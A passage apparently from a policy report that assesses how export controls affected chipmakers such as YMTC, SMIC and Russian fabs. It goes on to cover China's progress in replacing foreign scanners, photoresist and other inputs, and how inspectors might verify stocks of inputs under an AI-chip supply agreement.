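YMTC began a campaign to replace American suppliers in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time.

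The early signs for YMTC were bad. Cao and Pan reported in *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC said to be laying off* that the company began laying off up to 10% of its staff less than two months after it was blacklisted. Yole Group carried a report that supply problems might make YMTC postpone a second fab. According to eeNews Europe, TrendForce suggested that YMTC could be out of the market for modern flash memory by 2024.

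YMTC's parent company lost 19.18 billion yuan in 2023, more than its revenue of 18.74 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*). The controls were only part of the reason. Memory prices had also collapsed, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lost money on memory that year too.

TechInsights was still pessimistic about YMTC in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*. Foreign toolmakers had stopped servicing machines at YMTC's Wuhan site altogether, and the machines were showing signs of age. YMTC could not expand, and its research engineers had to spend time adjusting production machines. Its market share had fallen below 5%.

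A year later, YMTC's first two production phases were running at their full capacity of about 160,000 wafers a month, so the company had clearly not lost the use of its machines. A third phase, designed for another 100,000, was due to start by the end of 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Counterpoint Research estimated that YMTC had 14% of global NAND shipments in the second quarter, which put it third in the world. That figure may not be comparable with the earlier 5%, because the two firms may have measured market share differently.

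YMTC's profits are a much poorer measure of how well its fabs are running. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 47.04 billion yuan, about three times the quarterly average for 2025. But its average selling price for NAND was about 2.7 times the 2025 average, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026). If the rest of its revenue followed the same pattern, YMTC sold only about 9% more:

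2.98 / 2.73 ≈ 1.09

YMTC's full production lines are stronger evidence. In the earlier model, a fleet of 100 machines that received no parts after October 2022 would have had about 28 running by August 2026, even with cannibalisation. With 50 spares of each part at the start, it would have had about 46. YMTC was at full capacity, so it had probably found new sources of parts or replaced many machines.

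YMTC spent enough to have done both, paying about 96 billion yuan for buildings, machines and other long-term assets between 2023 and March 2026. Chinese toolmakers supplied more than half the equipment for its third Wuhan fab, according to Tom's Hardware. YMTC's recovery therefore supports Fouquet's argument that fabs can survive the departure of American toolmakers, but it doesn't show that the original machines could last four years without support.

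Technical progress seems to have slowed more than output. YMTC's memory chips are built from stacked layers of cells, and chips with more layers hold more data. The company moved from mass-producing 128-layer chips in 2021 to 232-layer chips in 2022. By 2025 it had started making a newer generation, but in August 2026 Caixin Global still described it as moving towards products with more than 300 layers. The research engineers who were maintaining machines could not spend that time developing new processes.

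### SMIC

SMIC had faced restrictions before 2022. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from delivering an EUV scanner to SMIC. In December 2020 the United States restricted SMIC's purchases of American equipment, but the strictest rule covered only items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below. Many machines can make both older and newer chips, so SMIC could still buy plenty of equipment. A supply clause with a similar definition would not cover most spare parts.

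SMIC developed its 7-nanometre process while it could still get foreign help, and it was already making some 7-nanometre chips before October 2022. American toolmakers could then install and repair machines in advanced Chinese fabs, and CSIS's industry sources reported that these companies sometimes did contract research on advanced processes too.

The cut-off of American support did not stop SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, which has since made tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. In late 2025, TechInsights identified a denser SMIC process in another Huawei phone, though it was still less dense than TSMC's or Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. SMIC took about four years to get from its first 7-nanometre chips to this process, while TSMC moved from 7 to 5 nanometres in about two. Much of the difference is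 probably due to SMIC's lack of EUV scanners rather than to lost servicing or parts.

Chinese fabs also had time to build up stocks. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200%, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. The average price of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by only about 20%, so Chinese buyers must have switched to much more advanced models.

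This buying included spare parts. According to CSIS, the heads of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, expected in July 2024 that Chinese customers would slow their purchases while they absorbed the equipment and parts already bought. When the Dutch licences for ASML parts seemed likely to lapse that year, Lithos Graphien expected Chinese companies to stockpile key items in the remaining four months. SMIC has not published its stocks of parts, so outsiders cannot tell how much those stocks contributed to its output.

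Some fabs also exploited gaps between the rules for older and advanced chips. Rhodium Group describes fabs that nominally made older chips but were connected by a "wafer bridge" to advanced fabs next door. Machines bought for the older-chip fab could then help make advanced chips. American officials responded in December 2024 by telling suppliers to treat physically connected fabs as a warning sign. The same arrangement could defeat an agreement that set generous rations for fabs making older chips, unless inspectors treated connected buildings as one site.

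American officials had expected poor maintenance to cut China's yields to critically low levels, according to Rhodium Group in late 2024. SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes, so they could be poor even though output has grown. But the lines were productive enough for others to try to follow. By April 2026, Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, was also trying to make 7-nanometre chips. The United States told Lam, KLA and Applied Materials to stop supplying two of Hua Hong's plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026).

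China has had more trouble with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI chip. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that by late November 2026 no Chinese memory maker was producing it in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own from an unnamed source. Chinese makers of ordinary memory had a record year. High-bandwidth memory was a new product for them, and controls may slow development more than established production. The contrast is only suggestive, because high-bandwidth memory is also hard to make in countries that face no controls.

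### Russia

The European Union, the United States and several Asian governments restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. ASML has delivered no spare parts to Russia since the sanctions began, according to Dutch News' *Russians have Dutch chip making machine for weapons* (2024).

The Dutch newspaper Trouw found parts for ASML machines in Russian customs records. Small importers received them at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, with help from Chinese intermediaries, according to The Moscow Times (2024). The parts fit machines from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Such machines could still make analogue chips for drones, according to Reuters' *Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* (2024).

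These parts were easy to find because the machines belong to the PAS 5500 family, which ASML still supports and sells refurbished. Many parts are on the market, particularly in China, according to EMSNow's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*. The best PAS 5500 machines can print features of about 90 nanometres, which matches the most advanced processes at Russia's main chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*.

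A small supply of parts can keep quite a large fleet running. In the model of 100 machines, each machine uses about 1.7 critical parts a year. If each of the 170 deliveries had contained one critical part of the right kind, they would have kept about 53 machines running over those 23 months. The real number was probably lower, because some deliveries must have been minor items or duplicates. But some may have contained several parts, and Trouw believed that Russian traders had bought many more than it could count.

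There is little evidence of what the fabs produced. In *Evidence of rudimentary Russian chip manufacturing operations surfaces*, van Gerven (2024) infers from the imports that Russia has at least one active production line, but notes that direct evidence is scarce. Yields at the fabs are not public. In 2024 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that about half of the Baikal processors packaged in Russia were defective, but foreign fabs had made the chips inside them, so the figure does not measure yields at Russian fabs. The size of Russia's stocks of parts before the invasion is also unclear.

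### Why the outcomes differed

The table sets out what each chipmaker lost and what it could still get.

| Case | Stage of production | What it lost | What it could still get | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Pilot line | American supplies, most foreign engineers, its process partner | Chinese machines, some chemicals | Stopped within about five months |
| South Korea, 2019 | Full production | Most Japanese hydrogen fluoride | Other acid suppliers, most photoresist, all servicing | No known stoppage |
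| YMTC, 2022 | Full production | American supplies and foreign servicing | Chinese machines, other foreign materials | Full capacity by 2026 |
| SMIC's advanced lines, 2022 | Early production | American parts and engineers | Dutch and Japanese servicing, materials | Grew |
| Russia's fabs, 2022 | Old processes | Official Western supplies | Resold parts, trade with China | Probably continued, amount unknown |

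Jinhua and YMTC are the most useful cases to compare. Both were state-backed Chinese memory makers that lost American suppliers, but Jinhua was still learning how to make its product. YMTC had years of production experience and its own engineers, and it had already been working to replace American suppliers for three years. If a state broke out of an agreement, its declared fabs would be more like YMTC, because they would already have working processes and trained staff. Jinhua is a better guide to what would happen to a fab that was still being built when the state left the agreement.

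Losing one supplier is much less serious when others sell the same thing. Korean chipmakers could buy hydrogen fluoride from China and Taiwan, and SMIC could keep its scanners running with ASML's help after Lam's engineers left. American, Dutch and Taiwanese companies all stopped working with Jinhua within days. A supply clause would have to bring about the same complete withdrawal by law and sustain it for several years.

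Many governments sanctioned Russia, but its machines were old enough to have a large second-hand market. The market for EUV parts is far smaller, since only ASML makes the scanners and it knows where each one is. DUV immersion scanners fall in between, with hundreds in use in China that a government could strip for parts. Russia's experience is therefore a warning mainly about older machines, for which plenty of parts can stay in circulation despite a ban by manufacturers.

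Materials are the largest gap in the evidence, because no government has cut off a large working fab from all foreign photoresist. Chinese fabs could still buy it from Japan after 2022. Jinhua is the only one of these chipmakers that reportedly ran out of materials, and the only one known to have stopped. This fits the expectation that consumables run out long before most machines fail, but it is weak evidence because Jinhua was a single pilot line that had also lost its engineers.

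Forecasts made soon after a cut-off were often too gloomy. Analysts at Samsung Securities wrote in November 2018 that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and the company now called CXMT to be forced out. Jinhua did stop, but CXMT had not been cut off, and by August 2026 its market value was approaching 4 trillion yuan, according to TrendForce. The prediction that YMTC might leave modern flash memory by 2024 was also wrong. Predictions that Chinese scanners would fail within a year of losing ASML's support deserve some scepticism too, although scanners are harder to replace than the American machines YMTC lost.

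### How an agreed cut-off would differ

Under an agreement, all the main supplier states would stop deliveries together and would know roughly how much stock the fabs had. Neither was true in any of these cases. Japan only required licences, and the United States acted against SMIC and YMTC while the Netherlands and Japan still allowed much of the trade. Western governments sanctioned Russia without China's cooperation. Jinhua lost its main suppliers almost completely, but no inspector had checked its stocks and no treaty required anyone to keep refusing to supply it.

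These differences would make an agreed cut-off more effective than most of the historical ones. YMTC's lines might not have reached full capacity if Chinese, Japanese and European suppliers of parts and materials had all refused to sell to it. But an agreement could not make Chinese suppliers stop selling to a Chinese fab once China had left the agreement. The historical cases are more informative about that weakness, because Chinese companies helped to replace the lost supplies in South Korea, at YMTC and in Russia.

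Advance warning, however, would help fabs withstand a cut-off. YMTC started looking for substitutes because it feared future controls, and SMIC bought machines while rules were still changing. A government that signed an agreement with a supply clause would know from the first day which inputs it might lose. It could spend years training engineers and testing domestic photoresist without exceeding any stock ceiling, and its fabs would then be better prepared for a cut-off than YMTC was in 2022.

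## Could domestic suppliers close the gap?

YMTC spent three years finding Chinese suppliers before it lost its American ones. A government that signed an agreement with a supply clause could spend ten years doing the same, so the value of the clause depends on how quickly domestic suppliers improve. China is the main case because its most advanced fabs still rely on foreign machines and materials, and its government has spent heavily to change that.

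Estimates of China's overall progress differ. Li and Gao's *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%* reports that domestic machines made up 35% of the chipmaking equipment used in China in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the 2025 share at 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021, and projects 39% by 2030. The two estimates may count different kinds of machine. Fabs bought many of their installed machines when the domestic share was lower, so they need more foreign spare parts than either figure suggests.

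### Etching and deposition

China has advanced furthest in deposition machines, which build up films, and etching machines, which cut patterns into them. Domestic makers supplied more than 40% of the ones China bought in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share was 25% in measuring machines and 18% in lithography, where most sales were for older chips and packaging. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, ranked fifth in the world by sales.

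ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition technology is at or near the level that advanced chips require. Chinese companies could not quickly replace a whole fleet of foreign machines, but they can supply many of the parts that wear out. Unauthorised vendors that sell parts made from leaked designs are also common in the industry.

Switching to Chinese equipment significantly reduced yield at both SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Both companies kept using it, and chipmakers gave local toolmakers the settings and data from their foreign machines to help the toolmakers improve.

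Lower quality hurts AI chips more than phone chips, because a large chip is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of chips without one is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. SemiAnalysis estimated D at about 0.14 for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). At that rate, about 33% of AI chips with an area of 8 square centimetres would be free of defects. If domestic inputs doubled the defect rate, only 11% would be. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the share would fall from 87% to 76%. Chipmakers can sell some AI chips with their faulty sections switched off, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, a domestic material that works well enough for phones could cost an AI chip line much of its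 output.

### Lasers, optics and stages

Scanner parts are much harder to replace. Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for argon fluoride lasers, according to Tom's Hardware. The main Chinese maker, Beijing RSLaser, has a prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second and suits scanners for 90- and 65-nanometre chips.

RSLaser probably could not replace the light sources in ASML's immersion scanners today, although ChinaTalk suggests that it could do so in ASML's machines. Lasers for immersion scanners typically fire 6,000 pulses a second, while RSLaser's prototype fires about 4,000, so at equal energy per pulse it would deliver only two-thirds as much light. Its light would also need an extremely narrow range of wavelengths, because the scanner's lens cannot focus different wavelengths at the same point. Rebuilding worn chambers for existing Cymer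 lasers may be more realistic for a Chinese company than supplying a complete laser.

The German company Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983. The Dutch company VDL supplies the wafer stage for ASML's newest EUV machine. Chinese optics suppliers mostly grew out of universities and state research institutes and lack Zeiss's decades of commercial production, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. China's market share in lenses and stages is not public. Because lenses last much longer than lasers, a lack of domestic lasers would probably affect a fab sooner than a lack of domestic lenses.

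Coating machines are another weak point. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the market in 2022, and its chief executive put its share at 100% for EUV production. China's Kingsemi makes coating machines for 28-nanometre chips and is working towards 14. A fab that replaced only its coating machine would have to match the new one mechanically and thermally to the scanner beside it.

### Photoresist

Chinese makers' share of the market for KrF and ArF photoresist remains below 1%, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Japan's JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm and the American company DuPont sell about 85% of the world's photoresist. China meets more than 20% of its own demand only for the older types used in power chips and LEDs.

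It is unclear whether the 1% refers to the world market or to China's. Mainland China bought about 28.4% of the world's semiconductor materials in 2024, according to Liao's *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up*. If the 1% is a share of the world market and China buys a similar fraction of the world's photoresist, domestic makers could be meeting up to 3.5% of Chinese demand.

Market share is also a poor guide to how much photoresist China could make in an emergency. Nata Opto-electronic, a Chinese chemical company, can produce 50 tonnes of ArF photoresist a year. Its product first passed a customer's qualification in December 2020, but Tom's Hardware found little sign of large sales since. If each coat takes 2 millilitres and a litre weighs about a kilogram, 50 tonnes is enough for 25 million coats. A fab that started 20,000 wafers a month and used 80 coats of ArF photoresist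 on each would need 19.2 million coats a year.

One Chinese plant might have enough capacity to supply photoresist for a whole advanced fab, but such fabs do not trust its product. Chipmakers have good reason to avoid the risk of switching while Japanese photoresist is available, but that reason would disappear after a cut-off. An agreement should therefore count the capacity of domestic plants as well as their sales.

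Another Chinese company, Xuzhou B&C, says its ArF immersion photoresist covers the 45- to 28-nanometre generations and can extend to 14. Its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, hopes to mass-produce the core advanced products within five years. The company makes its own polymers and photoacid generators and has supplied JSR since 2012. China therefore already makes some photoresist ingredients, which a government could store for longer than the finished liquid.

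Official targets are much more ambitious. China aimed to make 40% of its photoresist by 2026, up from about 10% in 2024, according to TrendForce. Those figures cover all types, so cheap photoresist for older chips could account for much of the increase. But Chinese suppliers have begun to move from pilot tests to mass supply, Li reported in *China's photoresist push moves from lab wins to mass supply*.

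JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu together hold about 90% of the EUV photoresist market, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. Chinese EUV photoresist is still at the research stage. This matters little to China for now, since its fabs have no EUV scanners to use it in.

### Masks, gases and other materials

Japanese companies also dominate the supply of EUV mask blanks. MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* lists Hoya, Shin-Etsu and AGC of Japan and S&S Tech of South Korea among the main producers of mask blanks. It also lists a Chinese company, Changzhou Fusion New Material, apparently because it took over a business from South Korea's SK Enpulse. Buying a foreign maker can be much faster than developing a product, so an agreement would also have to cover changes of ownership.

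China's independent mask makers mainly serve older chips. Luwei Optoelectronics supplies masks for 90-nanometre chips and above, and customers have validated its masks for 40 and 28 nanometres, according to a summary of company reports posted by tphuang and PopularScience. China can do more than these firms suggest, because SMIC has its own mask shop and makes 7-nanometre chips. Chinese mask shops still depend on foreign machines. The leading makers of multi-beam mask writers are IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan, and no Chinese company is known to sell a comparable machine. Mitsui Chemicals and Shin-Etsu lead in pellicles, although a government could run EUV masks without them.

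China is stronger in gases. Huate Gas, Jinhong Gas and several other companies sell speciality gases to Chinese fabs, and Liao notes that industry reports often put the domestic share of these gases above that of advanced photoresist. Gaps remain in the gases for the most advanced processes. Chinese makers of acids and solvents have progressed even faster because they could build on a very large chemical industry. Anji Technology makes polishing slurry, and Dinglong makes polishing pads. Advanced precursors are a weak point because each must suit a particular deposition machine and process.

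Domestic supply changes the earlier ranking of materials, which did not account for it. A ceiling on speciality gases would probably have less effect in China than their second-place ranking suggests, and precursors should be treated separately. ArF immersion photoresist would still rank first.

The table summarises China's position. Where no reliable domestic share is public, it gives a judgement.

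| Input | Leading foreign makers | Chinese makers | Domestic share | Most advanced Chinese product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArF scanner lasers | Cymer, Gigaphoton, Coherent | RSLaser | Probably small | Prototype for 65 nm scanners |
| Scanner optics and stages | Zeiss, VDL | Research institutes and spin-offs | Not public | Parts for 28 nm test machines |
| Coating machines | Tokyo Electron | Kingsemi | Probably small | 28 nm |
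| Etching and deposition machines | Lam, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC | Over 40% of purchases in 2025 | Near the level for advanced chips |
| KrF photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu | Kehua, Xuzhou B&C | Below 1% of the market | 45 nm |
| ArF immersion photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Xuzhou B&C, Nata | Below 1% of the market | 28 nm, perhaps 14 |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu | None in production | None | Research |
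| Mask blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu, AGC, S&S Tech | Changzhou Fusion New Material | Probably small | Unclear |
| Advanced mask writers | IMS, NuFlare | None known | Probably none | Unclear |
| Pellicles | Mitsui Chemicals, Shin-Etsu | Unclear | Not public | Unclear |
| Speciality gases | Linde, Air Liquide | Huate, Jinhong, Yoke | Above advanced photoresist | Gaps at the most advanced processes |

### Sending everything to one fab

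National figures understate how well domestic suppliers could support a breakout, because a government could send their whole output to the fabs that make AI chips. Suppose domestic makers meet 3.5% of China's demand for ArF immersion photoresist, and AI chip fabs account for a tenth of that demand. If all the domestic photoresist went to those fabs, it would cover 35% of their needs. If domestic makers met 10% of national demand, their output would cover all of those fabs' needs, and a stock ceiling on photoresist would no longer limit them.

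The domestic photoresist would have to be good enough for AI chips, and most of what China makes today is for older chips. Other fabs would also lose their supply, so phones, cars and appliances would become scarce more quickly. But the calculation means governments could not wait for China to reach 50% self-sufficiency before worrying about the ceiling. The relevant measure is how much suitable material China can make compared with what its AI chip fabs would use at full speed.

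### Third-party parts and local engineers

Chinese fabs have fitted their ASML scanners with unofficial parts, including wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Some parts came from machines dismantled outside China and others from suppliers in legal grey areas. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

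Stages and optics are among the hardest parts to transfer between scanners, so if the fabs did replace them and improve overlay, recalibration without the maker's help is possible, though difficult. The fabs have not published their results, so nobody outside can tell how many attempts failed or how long the repaired machines lasted.

ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can service most machines in China but cannot use American spare parts under export controls. Chinese fabs have therefore already lost some of their official supply of parts. Unofficial parts may be one reason the fabs have kept running.

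As in Russia, second-hand parts could keep arriving after official suppliers stop. An agreement could require owners of immersion scanners to register each machine they retire and to return its lasers, stages and lenses to the maker.

ChinaTalk argues that if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew, fabs could hire the companies' local engineers at higher pay. Some specialised jobs might still need staff from the Netherlands.

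The argument is convincing for routine work. Jinhua lost its engineers quickly, but many of them were Taiwanese and faced legal risks if they stayed. A Chinese engineer in Shanghai would have much less reason to leave, and no inspector could stop a Chinese citizen from repairing a Chinese fab's machine. These engineers would still lose access to ASML's diagnostic software, its data from other fabs and its specialists at head office. They could replace a worn part if they had a spare, but most could not make a new laser chamber or polish a lens.

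Chinese-made scanners are the best evidence that Chinese companies cannot yet make all these parts. Many of the scanners' critical components still come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and supplier delays limited production in 2026. A scanner maker with strong government backing and the goal of self-sufficiency would use good domestic parts if it could get them.

### Chinese-made scanners

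A domestic scanner would weaken the supply clause more than any single domestic spare part, because the fab could then replace a whole worn-out foreign machine. SMEE, a state-backed company founded in 2002, has been trying to build one the longest. It produced a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but never achieved lasting sales. Nikkei Asia quotes an equipment executive who saw an SMEE machine at a customer's fab and heard that it still didn't work properly after a year.

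A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has connections to Huawei. In September 2025, SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, which the Financial Times compared with an ASML model from 2008.

Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters in July, identified the state-owned company Aishengna as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion scanners. The company had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng and planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The identification came from a single unnamed source, who also thought the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

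Reports disagree on whether any of Aishengna's first five scanners have reached customers. Potkin wrote on 28 July that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive machines during the year. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated that Aishengna had already delivered all five. None of the companies publicly confirmed a delivery in these reports, and Aishengna has not published its scanner's speed or overlay.

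In November, SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking scanners and that these machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if that figure is accurate, the scanners could still depend seriously on imports. A scanner with nine out of ten components made domestically still can't print a wafer if its imported laser fails.

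### How long until volume production?

Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years but think it is unlikely to build a viable EUV scanner within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They studied patents for light sources and lasers and judged China's technology to be about as mature as ASML's was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. ASML took another 15 years to mass-produce EUV machines, and at the same pace China would do so in 2041. Patents show where companies are doing research, but they are a poor guide to whether a machine can run for months without breaking down.

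The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expects a longer wait. It predicts that immersion scanners capable of making 7-nanometre chips will enter large-scale commercial use in China between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as the midpoint. For EUV scanners that can make 5-nanometre chips, its range is 2037 to 2044.

The group reached these dates by applying the past pace of ASML and the wider industry to China. In one method, it matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7-nanometre production eight years after 2007, and TSMC began commercial production at that level 11 years after 2007. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 and 2036. In another method, the group used the time the whole industry had taken and counted from SMEE's early years, which gave 2032 and 2038.

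The two forecasts are less contradictory than they look, because UBS's covers immersion scanners of any kind, including ones that can make only 28-nanometre chips in volume, while the AI Futures Project's uses a much stricter standard. China may also progress faster than ASML did, because it already knows which designs worked and can study ASML's machines, hire its former staff and steal its secrets. But ASML had the world's best chipmakers and component suppliers to work with. A supply of basic immersion scanners seems plausible around 2030, with reliable 7-nanometre machines some years later.

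But a Chinese scanner would not have to be a commercial success to support a breakout. A scanner that exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time could make about 51,000 exposures a month. If the finest layers of each AI chip wafer took 80 immersion exposures, five such scanners could handle about 3,200 wafers a month, and 25 could handle about 16,000. Assuming 30 working chips per wafer, as before, five scanners could handle the finest layers of nearly 100,000 AI chips a month.

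Those figures assume overlay good enough for multiple patterning, which nobody has demonstrated on a Chinese scanner. Without it, the yield on large AI chips could be close to zero. The government could still use domestic machines for the coarser layers and keep its best ASML scanners for the finer ones. Five machines are only about 4% of the roughly 130 immersion scanners ASML ships in a year, but they could matter a great deal to a government interested in one type of chip.

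EUV is further away. Chinese researchers completed a prototype in early 2025 that produces EUV light but had made no working chips as of the latest reports. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. One Chinese research group has produced about 100 watts of EUV light by a different method, compared with around 600 watts in ASML's production machines. The prototype uses salvaged ASML parts and components from second-hand markets, so tighter control of those parts would slow the project.

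### Do controls speed up substitution?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would make China develop competing technology faster, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML would lose sales under the act, and Global Times, which published the article, is a Chinese state-run newspaper, so both had an interest in the argument. It still deserves a serious answer because a supply clause would give China the same incentive.

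There is good evidence that controls change what Chinese chipmakers buy. Before they lost access to foreign suppliers, most preferred the best machine on the market. Afterwards, they tested domestic machines even when this lowered their yield, which gave domestic toolmakers the practice in real fabs that they had lacked. YMTC used to get about half its equipment from American companies and is now moving towards fabs built mostly with Chinese machines. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers grew by 473% between 2019 and 2024, according to Nikkei Asia, though a boom in fab construction also contributed.

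The usual reply is that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the main American controls. CSIS traces the policy to at least 2006. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic makers to supply half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines by 2020, and to produce immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. China also came to dominate solar panels and built a strong electric car industry without comparable American restrictions, partly by learning from foreign companies in the country.

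CSIS also distinguishes China's desire to replace imports from its ability to do so. The controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese leaders but left toolmakers free to buy American components and advice. Later controls cut off much of that help, and the growth of toolmakers' research spending slowed somewhat, though it stayed high. China has made the least progress in lithography, where foreign governments have restricted its access to the best machines for years. Lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, so it's unclear how much of the slow progress is due to the controls.

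Both sides are probably right about different inputs. A cut-off speeds up substitution most where domestic products are nearly good enough and lack only customers, as with many etching machines and gases. It speeds up substitution less where Chinese companies don't yet know how to make the product. A supply clause focused on lasers, optics and advanced photoresist would therefore encourage substitution less than a broad ban. South Korea's experience after 2019 supports this, since the country replaced hydrogen fluoride much more successfully than photoresist.

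### Limiting substitutes under a treaty

With export controls, governments can only try to stay ahead of domestic substitutes, but an agreement could limit them directly. China could declare its makers of scanner parts and advanced photoresist and accept a cap on their output. In return, foreign suppliers would guarantee deliveries to its declared fabs.

The limit would have to apply to a plant's capacity, such as the size of its reactors, blending tanks and filtering equipment, and not just its annual output. Otherwise, a plant that could make 50 tonnes of photoresist but was allowed to make only five could return to full production soon after the state left the agreement. Some of this equipment also makes ordinary chemicals, so inspectors could not simply count every tank.

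Qualification offers a better point of control. A laboratory can develop a new photoresist in secret, but a fab must run many wafers with it to show whether it works in production. An agreement could forbid declared fabs to test substitutes for listed inputs without approval, and inspectors could check production records for unexplained trial runs. A state that broke out of the agreement would then have to begin its trials after supplies were cut off, while its stocks were running down, which could delay it by many months. The rule would not stop tests in older fabs outside the agreement, and those tests could still reveal most of a product's faults.

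The cap would need to reflect how much AI chip fabs use. If those fabs used a tenth of the country's ArF photoresist at full speed, a national cap of 5% would let a government cover half their needs. Half is the highest domestic share at which the three-month ceiling in the earlier example still has its full effect. China may already be close to the 5% cap, and its plant capacity may have passed it. For many gases and etching parts, China is well past that level, so a cap would mean closing existing businesses.

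China would have strong reasons to refuse. It would be giving up a two-decade-old policy in exchange for promises from governments that have cut off its companies before. It might more easily accept a narrower deal that limited products for advanced chips but not those for chips in cars and appliances. But an ArF immersion photoresist that works at 28 nanometres may also serve the coarser layers of an AI chip, so the two kinds of product would be hard to separate.

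If an agreement capped China's photoresist plants, Chinese negotiators could demand a cap on new rare-earth refineries in the United States and Japan in return. Fabs elsewhere depend on Chinese rare earths, gallium and germanium, and on Chinese fluorspar and tungsten, which chemical companies use to make some of the gases for etching and deposition. Japan's photoresist industry also buys some ingredients from China. In January 2026, during a dispute with Japan, China put export controls on dual-use goods, including rare earths, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged photoresist*. Other countries are now trying to replace these Chinese supplies, as China is trying to replace Japanese photoresist.

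## Could inspectors verify stocks and catch diversion?

A stock ceiling works only if inspectors know how much a fab holds and how much it uses. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with uranium and plutonium, and they rely mainly on bookkeeping, backed by on-site measurements.

### How nuclear accounting works

The IAEA divides a nuclear plant into zones called material balance areas. In each zone, the operator measures what enters and leaves, and periodically counts or weighs everything inside. Inspectors compare the result with the records. Any gap is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The formula in the IAEA's safeguards glossary amounts to

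MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Reactor fuel assemblies are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them and the MUF should be zero. Powders and liquids rarely balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. The glossary lists an expected uncertainty of 0.3% at a plant that makes uranium fuel, 1% at one that recovers plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% in a waste store.

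Inspectors also study operating records. A reactor's power output, for example, shows how much plutonium it should have produced. A fab's records could show how much photoresist it should have used and how worn its lasers should be.

### Applying the method to a fab

Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and coats each one 40 times. Its coating machines' logs should show about 800,000 coats a month. The scanners' logs and the records of which photomasks the fab loaded should show a similar number of exposures. If the coating logs show 880,000 coats, the fab has to explain the extra 80,000. Some could be test wafers, or wafers that it stripped and coated again after a bad exposure.

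The method suits some inputs much better than others. The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Input | How inspectors could estimate use | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Laser chambers, droplet generators, stages, lenses | Serial numbers, pulse counts, machine-hours | Very good |
| Photomasks and EUV blanks | Identity of each plate, scanner logs | Good, for plates the state has declared |
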